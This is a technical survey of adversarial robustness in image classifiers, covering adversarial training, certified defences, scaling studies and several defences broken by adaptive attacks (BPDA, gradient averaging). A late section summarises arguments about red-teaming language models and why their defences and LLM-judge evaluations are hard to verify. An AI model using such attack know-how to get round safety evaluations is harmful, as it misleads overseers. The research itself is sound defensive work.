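The best defended networks classify about 75% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly when an attacker may change every pixel value by up to 8/255. An ordinary network scores about zero under the same conditions. On ImageNet, the best figure is 62%, with changes limited to half that size. The best scores on both datasets come from networks trained on adversarial examples, and they are upper bounds on the networks' true robustness. Other methods can prove robustness, but so far only against much smaller changes.

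### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues described a robust network as the solution to two nested problems:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the allowed change δ that most raises the loss on image x. In the outer problem, the defender looks for weights θ that keep this worst-case loss low on average. If the loss stays near zero for every allowed change, no attack within the budget can succeed.

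Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so adversarial training uses PGD to approximate it. For each batch of training images, the procedure is:

1. Move each image to a random point within the budget.
2. Take several PGD steps that raise the loss. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2/255.
3. Compute the gradient for the weights at the attacked images and update the weights as usual.
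4. Discard the attacked images and attack the next batch using the updated network.

The third step treats the attacked image as fixed, even though changing the weights slightly changes the best attack. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions. When the attack is already the worst possible, adjusting it slightly makes almost no difference to the loss, so only the direct effect of the weights matters. Training a real network doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because the ReLU has a kink and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but the worst-case training loss still fell steadily in practice.

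The attack used in training has to be strong. The networks that Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at the full budget were defenceless against a stronger attack, as were Qin and colleagues' networks trained with one or two PGD steps. The network also has to be large enough. Some small networks that learned the ordinary task well gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD. A residual network with layers ten times the usual width reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training, it reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Attacks made on a separately trained copy were weaker and left the adversarially trained network with 64.2% accuracy.

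The main drawback of adversarial training is the computing time it takes. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation. A rough count gives about the same answer. An ordinary training step runs the network forwards, works backwards through the layers, and computes the gradient for the weights. If each of these takes one unit of computation, the step takes three. An attack step doesn't need the weight gradient, so it takes two units, and ten attack steps take 20. The weight update adds three units, or six if it also uses the clean image. The total is 23 to 26 units, roughly eight to nine times as much as an ordinary step.

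### TRADES

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to control how much in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the robust error into two parts. The natural error is the share of inputs the network gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share of inputs it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary.

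In one of their examples, the two parts conflict completely. The inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, and the correct label alternates between two values at intervals of ε. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but an attacker can push every input across a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same label is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term. For two classes, labelled 1 and −1, it solves

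$$\min_{f}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\phi\big(f(x)\,y\big)+\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(f(x)\,f(x')/\lambda\big)\right]$$

where the sign of f gives the predicted label and φ is a loss that shrinks as its argument grows. The first term rewards a correct answer on the clean image. The second penalises the network if an allowed change can move its output away from its own answer on the clean image, whether or not that answer is right. A smaller λ favours robustness over accuracy. With more than two classes, the second term measures the difference between the two lists of class probabilities, as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) sets out. Because this term doesn't use the true label, it also works on unlabelled images.

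Zhang and colleagues reported that their defence reached a robust accuracy of about 57% on CIFAR-10, while the defences they compared it with reached at most 47%. Much of that advantage turned out to depend on when training stopped.

### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, accuracy on new images usually improves or holds roughly steady as training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that continuing adversarial training too long makes robust accuracy on new images worse. On CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy jumped to 56.8% soon after the first cut in the size of the weight updates, then fell to 48.6% while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. The same thing happened on every dataset they tried.

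| Dataset and l-infinity budget | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The remedy is to stop training early. Plain adversarial training, stopped at its best point, matched the published TRADES result of 56.6%. TRADES also overfits. In Rice and colleagues' own run, it peaked at 55.9% and ended at 49.4%. They chose the best point using the test images, which slightly inflates the peak figures but can't explain the drops of seven or eight points.

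Changing the network's size did not prevent the overfitting. Penalties on the weights and altered copies of the training images did not improve much on early stopping. Adding unlabelled images was the one partial exception, sometimes giving better results. This fits Schmidt and colleagues' argument that robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning.

Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) proved in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that large networks can fit attacked training data almost perfectly and still be robust on new data, if the classes are well separated and the data are good enough. Robust overfitting is therefore not mathematically inevitable. However, they constructed these networks by hand, so the proof doesn't show that training would produce them.

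### Progress on CIFAR-10

The table lists RobustBench scores on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, from an undefended network to the current leader. Salvatore and colleagues tested the undefended network, which had a clean accuracy of 94.78%. The scores from 2019 to 2021 appear in a copy of the leaderboard in *Initial Query*, a page on the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website. The exception is the 43.21%, which is the leaderboard's score for a quick training method by Wong, Rice and Kolter.

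| Network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary wide residual network | 0% |
| Quick training with a one-step attack (2020) | 43.21% |
| Extra unlabelled photographs (2019) | 59.53% |
| Extra photographs, and training against changes to the weights as well as the images (2020) | 60.04% |
| 18-layer network with 100 million synthetic images (2021) | 58.50% |
| 70-layer wide network with images from a better generator (2023) | 70.69% |
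| Similar training with a modified architecture (2023) | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network (2024) | 73.71% |
| *MeanSparse* (2024) | 75.28% |

Extra training data made the first big difference. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers at first added real photographs from elsewhere. They later switched to images from diffusion models, networks that turn random noise into new images step by step and can produce as many as needed. An 18-layer network trained with 100 million of these images came within two points of much wider networks that had used extra photographs.

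Size also helped. A wide 70-layer network, trained on synthetic images in the same 2021 work as the 18-layer one, reached about 66.1%, nearly eight points more. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reached 70.69% with the same 70-layer design, mainly by using a better image generator. The modified architecture added only 0.38 points. These comparisons are rough because training settings changed along with the data and the networks.

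### Fitted curves and a predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues measured the effects of size and data more systematically. They trained eight wide residual networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images from generators of varying quality. Their measure of quality was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match. One of the curves they fitted was

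$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}}+E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\kappa}$$

where L is the TRADES loss on test images, N the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The other letters are constants set by the fit. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second. The third remains however large the network and the dataset become. It was 0.56 for a generator with an FID of 1.76, and the fit predicts 0.48 for a perfect one. The curve also predicted the results for two generators that the researchers had left out of the fit.

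The fit implied that earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute as the 70.69% network, which has 267 million parameters, to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images, and it reached 71.59%. Size was therefore not the main limit here, even though small networks can't be smooth under the law of robustness. Their best network, with 94 layers and 500 million training samples, reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy.

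More compute alone will not raise robust accuracy much further. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that it levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. Approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Their best network used a little over 10²¹ operations. The prediction is approximate because it extrapolates across almost nine orders of magnitude. It also assumes wide residual networks trained with TRADES, so a different method could have a different limit.

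### Can people classify the attacked images?

Some of the remaining errors may come from the attacked images rather than the network. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three people the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong, and the people classified about 64% of them correctly on average. If people also classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. GPT-4, a model that can describe images, classified only 44% of the 2,629 images correctly.

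The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning the attack had left no recognisable object of the original class. In 39% of these, the attack had created a picture of something else, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for humans to 96.46%.

This weakens the usual assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters the true label, since it apparently can for about 7% of the test set. It also fits the observation that robust networks rely on patterns people recognise, since an attacker has to alter those patterns to fool the networks. People rarely fall for attacks on undefended networks unless they have very little time to look.

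The human estimate is less reliable than its two decimal places make it look. All three people tested were members of the research team, and nobody tested them on the 7,371 images that the network got right. The attacks also targeted the network, not the people, so the figure doesn't measure how robust human vision is. An attack on a different network would produce different images and probably a different human score, so it may be partly luck that the two figures are both near 90%.

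### Scores since the scaling study

*MeanSparse* raised the leading CIFAR-10 score to 75.28% by modifying a network after adversarial training. It records each feature's mean and standard deviation over the training set, then replaces values close to the mean with the mean itself before each activation function. This prevents an attacker from combining many small changes to features near their means, while larger signals pass through. Clean accuracy stayed at 93.6%. Blocking small variations also flattens the network's response, which can mislead attacks that follow the gradient, so the reliability of this gain depends more than most on how thorough the attacks were.

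The same method holds the top places on the other leaderboards that *VanillaBench* covers. On ImageNet, a large transformer reached 62.12% at a budget of 4/255, with 78.80% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the best network reached 44.78% at 8/255, with 75.13% clean accuracy. *VanillaBench*, which Niklas Bunzel compiled in July 2026, found no model on RobustBench more recent than 2024.

In the newer paper *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) claims a higher score outside the leaderboard. The method replaces a robust network's last layer with one that compares the image's features with a typical example of each class. In Wang's own tests, this change to Bartoldson and colleagues' network raised robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. The best result on a sample of 5,000 ImageNet images was 60.6%.

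These figures need independent confirmation. The typical examples depend partly on the other images in the batch, and a tiny change can shift them abruptly, which makes the gradient unreliable for attacks. Wang acknowledges the problem and designed attacks to get around it, including a black-box attack and attacks that use smoother substitutes for the network. Other researchers may still find stronger attacks.

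### How much clean accuracy do defences lose?

*VanillaBench* compares the clean accuracy of 186 robust networks with that of undefended ones. How much accuracy the robust networks lose depends heavily on the baseline. The table gives average losses in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Against the best undefended network | Against the same or a similar architecture | Against exactly the same architecture | Ten most robust, against the best undefended network |
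|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

The first column reflects differences in design and training data as well as the accuracy lost to robustness. Comparing defended and undefended versions of the same architecture is fairer, but published figures for undefended versions were available for only about half the networks. The averages also include models from as far back as 2018, so they overstate the loss for current CIFAR-10 networks. An ordinary wide residual network scores 95% to 96%, only about two points above the current leader. That gap may understate the loss, because the leader trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images and the ordinary network did not.

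On harder datasets, defended networks are still much less accurate on clean images. The most robust ImageNet network misclassifies 21.2% of them, compared with 9% for the best undefended network.

Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, reduce the loss of accuracy on clean images by mixing the output probabilities of an ordinary network and a robust one. This works because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. If the robust network has 80% of the weight, the mixture stays correct even when an attacker makes the ordinary network certain of a wrong class, as long as the robust network gives the right class a lead of more than 25 percentage points. On a clean image, if the robust network gives a wrong class slightly more probability than the right one, an ordinary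 network that is confident in the right class can correct the mistake.

A third network adjusts the weights according to whether the image seems to have been attacked. On CIFAR-100, the combination reached 85.21% clean and 38.72% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is ten points higher than that of the most robust network on the leaderboard today, and its robust accuracy is six points lower.

### Proofs by randomised smoothing

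A better attack can't lower a certified score. The most widely used way to certify large networks is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The method adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer.

Suppose the network gives class A for a share p_A of the noisy copies and the runner-up, class B, for a share p_B. An attacker shifts the image by a change of l2 length r. The noisy copies of the original and the shifted image overlap a great deal, so the shares can't change much. The worst case is a network with a flat boundary at right angles to the attack. The shift then moves the centre of the noise r/σ standard deviations towards that boundary, so class A keeps a share of at least

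$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. By the same reasoning, class B's share rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). Class A is certain to stay ahead until the two limits meet, which happens at the radius

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

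With σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.99 and 0.01, the two inverse values are about 2.33 and −2.33. The radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. With shares of 0.8 and 0.2, it falls to 0.42. More noise increases the radius for given shares, but also makes the images harder to classify.

The exact shares are unknown, so the method estimates them from a sample and leaves a small margin for sampling error. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies in a sample get the same answer, the certified radius at 99.9% confidence can't exceed about 1.9 for σ = 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random noise gives an ordinary network little protection. In this method, the guarantee comes from the vote, and noise training only helps the network classify the noisy copies.

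Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at an l2 radius of 0.5. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% by using a diffusion model to remove most of the noise from each copy before classifying it. Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant need no sampling, because the margin from a single pass gives the safe distance, but their certificates usually cover smaller changes. In 2023, Hu and colleagues certified about 70% of CIFAR-10 images this way at an l2 radius of 36/255, or 0.14.

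### Why certified and attacked scores are hard to compare

The ImageNet figures of 71% for smoothing and 62% for adversarial training can't be compared directly, because the first is for l2 changes of up to 0.5 and the second is for l-infinity changes of up to 4/255. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, so changing each of them by 4/255 gives an l2 length of about 6.1, twelve times the certified radius. An l2 change of 0.5, spread evenly, alters each value by only a third of one brightness step.

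The l-infinity budget also doesn't include everything in the l2 one. An attacker with an l2 budget of 0.5 could use it all to change a single value by 127 steps, while the l-infinity limit allows four. Certified and attacked accuracy can be compared only for the same network, norm and budget. The true robust accuracy then lies between the two, apart from the small chance of error in the sampling.

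### Changes that training did not cover

The same geometry limits what adversarial training can guarantee. A network that resists every l-infinity change of up to 8/255 is certain to resist l2 changes only up to 0.031, because a larger l2 change could alter a single value by more than 8/255. Researchers have to test separately for robustness to larger l2 changes, including the usual budget of 0.5.

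Mądry and colleagues found that some robustness carries over from one kind of change to another. Their MNIST network, trained at an l-infinity budget of 0.3, kept good accuracy under l2 changes of up to 4.5, which are large enough that some of the digits could confuse a person. But they measured this with PGD alone, which can overestimate robustness. The network's accuracy also fell sharply when they raised the attack's l-infinity budget slightly above 0.3.

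RobustBench ranks l2 and l-infinity robustness separately, and a different network leads each list. The best l2 score on CIFAR-10 is 87.28% at a budget of 0.5. Researchers have also extended adversarial training to image transformations and to several kinds of change at once, but they must choose those changes before training, and an attacker can choose others.

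## How have defences derived from the theories fared?

Most defences derived from theories of adversarial examples have failed under closer testing. Adversarial training, the most successful method, requires only an attack to train against and doesn't depend on any of the theories. Two theory-inspired alternatives, diffusion purification and the multi-resolution ensemble, seemed at first to match or beat it on CIFAR-10. Stronger attacks at 8/255 cut the robust accuracy of diffusion purification from about 71% to 46% and that of the multi-resolution ensemble from about 62% to 11%. Theory has been more useful for proving robustness and for showing that robust networks need more data.

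### Hidden gradients and the record of broken defences

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences, all from one 2018 conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which hid the direction an attacker needs to follow but left the adversarial examples in place. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) then circumvented 13 more published defences, even though their designers had tried adaptive attacks. The paper chose the 13 to illustrate different strategies, so the result does not show how often defences fail in general. No single attack strategy would have worked on all of them, and the paper concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

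*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, divides obfuscated gradients into three types. Attackers have a remedy for each:

- A step such as JPEG compression can leave the defence with no usable gradient. The attacker substitutes a smooth approximation of that step when computing the gradient, a technique called BPDA.
- A defence that randomly alters the image or the network gives a different gradient each time. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Averaging 100 independent draws cuts the random part tenfold.
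- A defence that runs a network many times in a row multiplies the slopes of all the runs. If each of 50 runs halves the slope, the final gradient is about a million billion times too small. The attacker can replace the long loop with a shorter one.

Designers may hide gradients without meaning to. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes severe gradient masking in networks whose only addition is an ordinary convolutional front end, with no step that blocks the gradient. Researchers often check for five warning signs, such as a one-step attack that succeeds more often than PGD. But *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) points out that some defences hide their gradients without showing these signs.

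The path an attack takes is also an unreliable guide to robustness. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained small networks on greyscale pictures of clothes and recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on 3,000 images per network. The average loss curves and the agreement between successive gradients looked much the same for adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies. The number of steps before the first mistake separated the networks better, which is unsurprising because robust accuracy counts the images that are classified correctly at every step.

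### Diffusion purification

If adversarial changes push an image off the data manifold, moving the image back before classifying it should undo the attack. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, built a defence on this idea called DiffPure. It first mixes the attacked image x_a with bell-curve noise z:

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,z$$

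Here α falls from 1 towards 0 as the chosen noise level t* rises. A diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The noise must be strong enough to mask the adversarial change without erasing the object. For CIFAR-10, t* is set to 0.1, which gives an α of about 0.9 with the usual noise schedule. The noise therefore has a standard deviation of about 41 brightness steps, five times the attacker's limit of 8.

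Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images steadily closer together. They also proved an upper limit on the distance between the purified image and the clean one. This limit never guarantees that purification brings an image closer to the clean one, because it equals the length of the attack plus two terms that grow with the noise. For a CIFAR-10 image at t* = 0.1, the first of these terms alone is about 14, while an attack within 8/255 has a length of at most 1.74.

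In its first tests on CIFAR-10, DiffPure had a clean accuracy of 89.02% on the whole test set and a robust accuracy of 70.64% under AutoAttack on a random sample of 512 test images. Among networks of the same design adversarially trained without extra data, the best had reached a robust accuracy of 65.24%. DiffPure also seemed to resist attacks it had not been prepared for. With another classifier, its accuracy was 55% under an attack that slightly warps the image, compared with 4.8% for a network trained on l-infinity attacks.

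These scores depended on how the attacker computed the gradient. Computing it through dozens of denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which reconstructs the intermediate steps by solving a second equation. The method is exact in theory, but numerical errors can make it inaccurate in practice. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead approximated the denoising with fewer steps and computed the gradient through them directly. *ADBM* (2024) used the full gradient, which took a lot of computation, and got nearly the same result.

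| Attack on DiffPure, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack, adjoint method (Nie and colleagues) | 70.64% |
| PGD, adjoint method (Lee and Kim) | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack, shortened denoising (Lee and Kim) | 63.60% |
| PGD, shortened denoising (Lee and Kim) | 46.84% |
| PGD, full gradient (*ADBM*) | 45.83% |

The choice of attack mattered as well as the gradient, since PGD averaged over 20 random draws was much more effective than AutoAttack. Some other purifiers fared worse in Lee and Kim's tests, with one falling from 75.59% to 24.06% and another from 47.18% to zero. But at the usual l2 budget of 0.5, DiffPure scored 79.45%, about what Nie and colleagues had reported.

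### Why purification helps at all

Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purification moves an attacked image further from the clean one rather than back towards it. On CIFAR-10, purification increased the average l2 distance to the clean image from 1.08 to 3.64. The images also became less similar to the originals on a standard measure of visual similarity.

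Most of that distance comes from the purifier's own randomness. When Yuezhang and Wei reused the same random numbers, purification shrank a cloud of slightly different images from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24. The purifier therefore weakens small changes, but it also moves the whole cloud. With the randomness fixed, purifiers that compressed the images more were more robust. Their analysis suggests that purifiers mainly compress off-manifold changes and leave changes along the manifold largely intact, so the off-manifold account partly explains why purification helps.

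The rest of the measured robustness comes from randomness that makes the best attack harder to find. Robust accuracy in Nie and colleagues' own tests dropped from 70.64% to 39.86% when they made the denoising deterministic, which hinted at this. Yuezhang and Wei cite a later test in which DiffPure scored 16.8% against an attacker who knew the random numbers. A real attacker would not know them in advance, so 16.8% may understate the protection, but the figures of about 46% are still only upper bounds.

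DiffPure now also looks less resistant to unfamiliar attacks than it did. *TARO* (2026) tested standard diffusion purification against DiffBreak, a 2025 attack that makes smooth changes outside the usual norm limits, and found 0% robust accuracy. *TARO* reports that the newer purifier it proposes did substantially better, though researchers may yet find stronger attacks on it.

A purifier is itself a neural network, so an attacker can look for changes that it fails to remove. Randomised smoothing with a diffusion model avoids this problem because its guarantee holds for any change within the certified radius.

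### Multi-resolution ensembles

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) based the defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* on human vision. A person's eyes make constant tiny movements, and objects away from the centre of view look blurred and less colourful. The researchers hypothesised that these varied views help make people robust, so they gave a network similarly varied views of each image. For CIFAR-10, the network receives four versions of an image at once, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side, each with random noise, a random shift, and small changes in contrast and colour.

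The defence also uses the network's intermediate layers. When an attack makes a network label a dog as a car, the activity in those layers still mostly resembles its response to a dog. Fort and Lakshminarayanan therefore trained a simple classifier on each layer and combined their scores with a rule called CrossMax. It shifts each layer's scores so that the highest is zero, does the same for each class across the layers, and then takes a score near the middle of the range for each class.

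Suppose an attack on an image of a dog makes one of three layers give "car" a score of 100 and "dog" a score of 10. The other two layers each give "car" 5 and "dog" 10. A plain average favours "car" by about 37 to 10. CrossMax gives "car" −5 and "dog" 0, so it correctly picks "dog".

Without adversarial training, the defence reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. Attacks on it also produced recognisable pictures of the target class, as attacks on robust networks usually do. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took this as further evidence that the defence was robust, since they had hypothesised that a network is robust if attacks on it look meaningful to people.

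In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its released code and attacked 100 images from each dataset. The first row below uses PGD, and each later row adds to the attack in the row above.

| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
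| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average the gradient over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More draws and a different loss, among other changes | 11.3% | 13.8% |

CrossMax had hidden the gradient. The layer that supplies the middling score changes as the image changes, so an attack that follows the gradient keeps going in the wrong direction. Another test could have revealed the problem earlier. The researchers retrained the last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and the original attack found one only 60% of the time.

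An earlier version of the evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but its attack contained an error. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured each round's budget from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255, more than half the full range of a pixel. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes the bug, which the evaluators acknowledged and fixed. It also gives a preliminary figure of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence, which is above the corrected 14% but less than half the original claim.

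Fort adds that some successful attacks within the budget also change what people see. At a lecture, most of the audience labelled an altered image of a house "road" and an altered image of the sea "mountain", as the network had. This is weak evidence because the audience saw only two such images and chose from a short list of labels, but it agrees with Bartoldson and colleagues' finding that some changes within 8/255 alter the visible object.

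This network produced recognisable perturbations but was still easy to fool, so such perturbations are a poor sign of robustness. According to Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, every defence without a proof has been broken except those based on adversarial training.

### What each account predicted

The table compares the accounts and the defences they suggest. Percentages are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10, at 8/255 unless the table gives another budget.

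| Account | Main prediction | Was it tested? | Suggested defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-linearity | Steep, nearly straight scores make networks fragile | Yes, gradient size predicts vulnerability to small attacks | One-step adversarial training, gradient penalties | Simple one-step training fails against PGD; penalties match adversarial training against small attacks |
| Boundary tilting | Fragile boundaries lean along directions in which the data hardly vary | In linear classifiers | Penalties on weights | Helps linear classifiers; adds little to adversarial training |
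| High dimension | On concentrated data, even a few errors put most inputs near one | Yes on spheres; real datasets seem to allow more robustness than networks achieve | None | None |
| Off-manifold directions | Attacks leave the set of natural images | Yes, but random changes leave it too | Purification | 71% at first, 46% under stronger attacks |
| High-dimensional class sets | Networks with lower-dimensional class sets are more robust | Yes, as a correlation across 18 networks | Lower the dimension of these sets | No established defence |
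| Non-robust features | A network can learn real classes from adversarial changes | Yes, and others reproduced it | Filter the training images | 21.9% at an l2 budget of 0.5, against 70.9% for adversarial training |
| Superposition | More features per dimension means more fragility | In small networks | Wider layers | Widening one layer raised 11.5% to 13.8% at 2/255 |
| Implicit bias | Training finds fragile solutions even when robust ones exist | Proofs and experiments on small networks | Finer labels, other activation functions | Finer labels helped in small tests; ordinary ten-class networks are still fragile |
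| Cost of robustness | Robust networks need more data and more parameters | Yes for data; size helps up to a point | More data, larger networks | Much of the progress since 2019, in combination with adversarial training |
| Mismatch with human vision | Varied views and several layers make a network robust | Only through the defence itself | Multi-resolution ensemble | 62% at first, 11% under adaptive attacks |

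TRADES and local-linearity regularisation also came from mathematical analysis, but both search for a worst-case change to each input during training, as adversarial training does. Local-linearity regularisation makes the loss more linear around each training input, which is the opposite of what the linearity explanation of adversarial examples would suggest.

### Why the explanations yield so few defences

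Many of the proofs concern networks with one hidden layer or random weights, which aren't used in practice. Melamed and colleagues' theorem covers networks with at most about eight hidden units for images like those in CIFAR-10. A defence derived for such networks may not work in one with millions of weights.

Most of the proofs also assume idealised data, such as points spread evenly over a sphere or clusters that lie far apart. A defence that works on simple data may not work on photographs. For example, Schmidt and colleagues' thresholding layer helped on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

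Even when a theorem applies to deep networks, its constants may be too loose to guide their design. For example, the law of robustness gives no useful minimum size for a CIFAR-10 network once its proven constants are included.

Some accounts mainly explain facts that researchers already knew. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* lists six, including the noise-like appearance of perturbations, transfer between networks, and the result of Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment. The theory of non-robust features also explains transfer and the relabelling experiment, so those facts can't show which account is right.

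An explanation can also be correct without providing a fix. If training leaves a network's response to off-manifold changes almost unconstrained, a designer still has to find a way to constrain it. A failed defence therefore does not refute the theory that inspired it. High scores are not confirmation either, since DiffPure gained some real robustness even though it moved images in the wrong direction.

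### Has theory helped?

Certified robustness is the best example of theory producing useful defences. Randomised smoothing and networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant come directly from mathematical arguments. They draw little on explanations of why adversarial examples exist, because a bound on how fast the output can change works whatever made the network vulnerable.

Theory also suggested that more data would help. Schmidt and colleagues argued that robust learning needs more examples, and a year later extra photographs began to raise CIFAR-10 scores.

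The case for crediting theory with the use of larger networks as a defence is weaker, because Mądry and colleagues had already seen small networks fail at adversarial training four years before Bubeck and Sellke published their general law linking size to robustness.

Adversarial training came from stating the goal as a worst-case problem and solving it approximately, without an agreed explanation of why adversarial examples exist. Later gains in robustness have come mainly from more data, more computing power and better image generators. The theories have been better at predicting experimental results, such as the relabelling result, than at producing defences.

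### Are the problems getting harder?

Researchers have made slow progress on adversarial robustness for images, even though the problem is unusually well defined. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call resistance to small perturbations a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved. They argue that the field has moved to language models, where the problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

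An attack on an image classifier succeeds if a small change to the image produces the wrong label. An attack on a language model may succeed by producing a harmful answer, and people disagree about what is harmful. There is also no natural limit on the size of the change, like the 8/255 per pixel used for images, because a language model should avoid harmful answers to every input, not only to inputs close to a given one. Without a bounded set of changes, designers have little basis for certifying that a model is robust.

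Defences for language models are also harder to test. Text comes in separate units, so an attacker can't adjust it smoothly along a gradient. Rando and colleagues say that people still find worse failures than automatic searches do, so a failed automatic attack is even weaker evidence of robustness than it is for images. Companies also change their models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and a defence that filters answers in much the same way can score almost perfectly while missing the same harmful answers as the judge.

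## Does a network's architecture affect its robustness?

Architecture affects robustness, but it can't replace adversarial training. In one comparison, a convolutional network and a transformer, both trained ordinarily, scored 0% under a standard ImageNet attack. Among adversarially trained networks, better design usually adds a few points on CIFAR-10 and somewhat more on ImageNet. Much of the robustness advantage that early studies attributed to transformers came from how researchers had trained them.

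### Ordinarily trained networks

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) found two flaws in the early comparisons. Some compared ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN with about 25 million parameters, with a transformer that had about 86 million. Some also trained the two types on different data, for different lengths of time and with different augmentation (random alterations to the training images). They instead compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million parameters, and trained both on ImageNet for 100 passes through the data. Both reached about 77% accuracy on clean images.

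The transformer was still slightly more robust to extremely small changes. When AutoAttack could change each pixel value by up to 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step, DeiT-S scored 22.1% and ResNet-50 scored 17.8%. At the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255, both scored zero.

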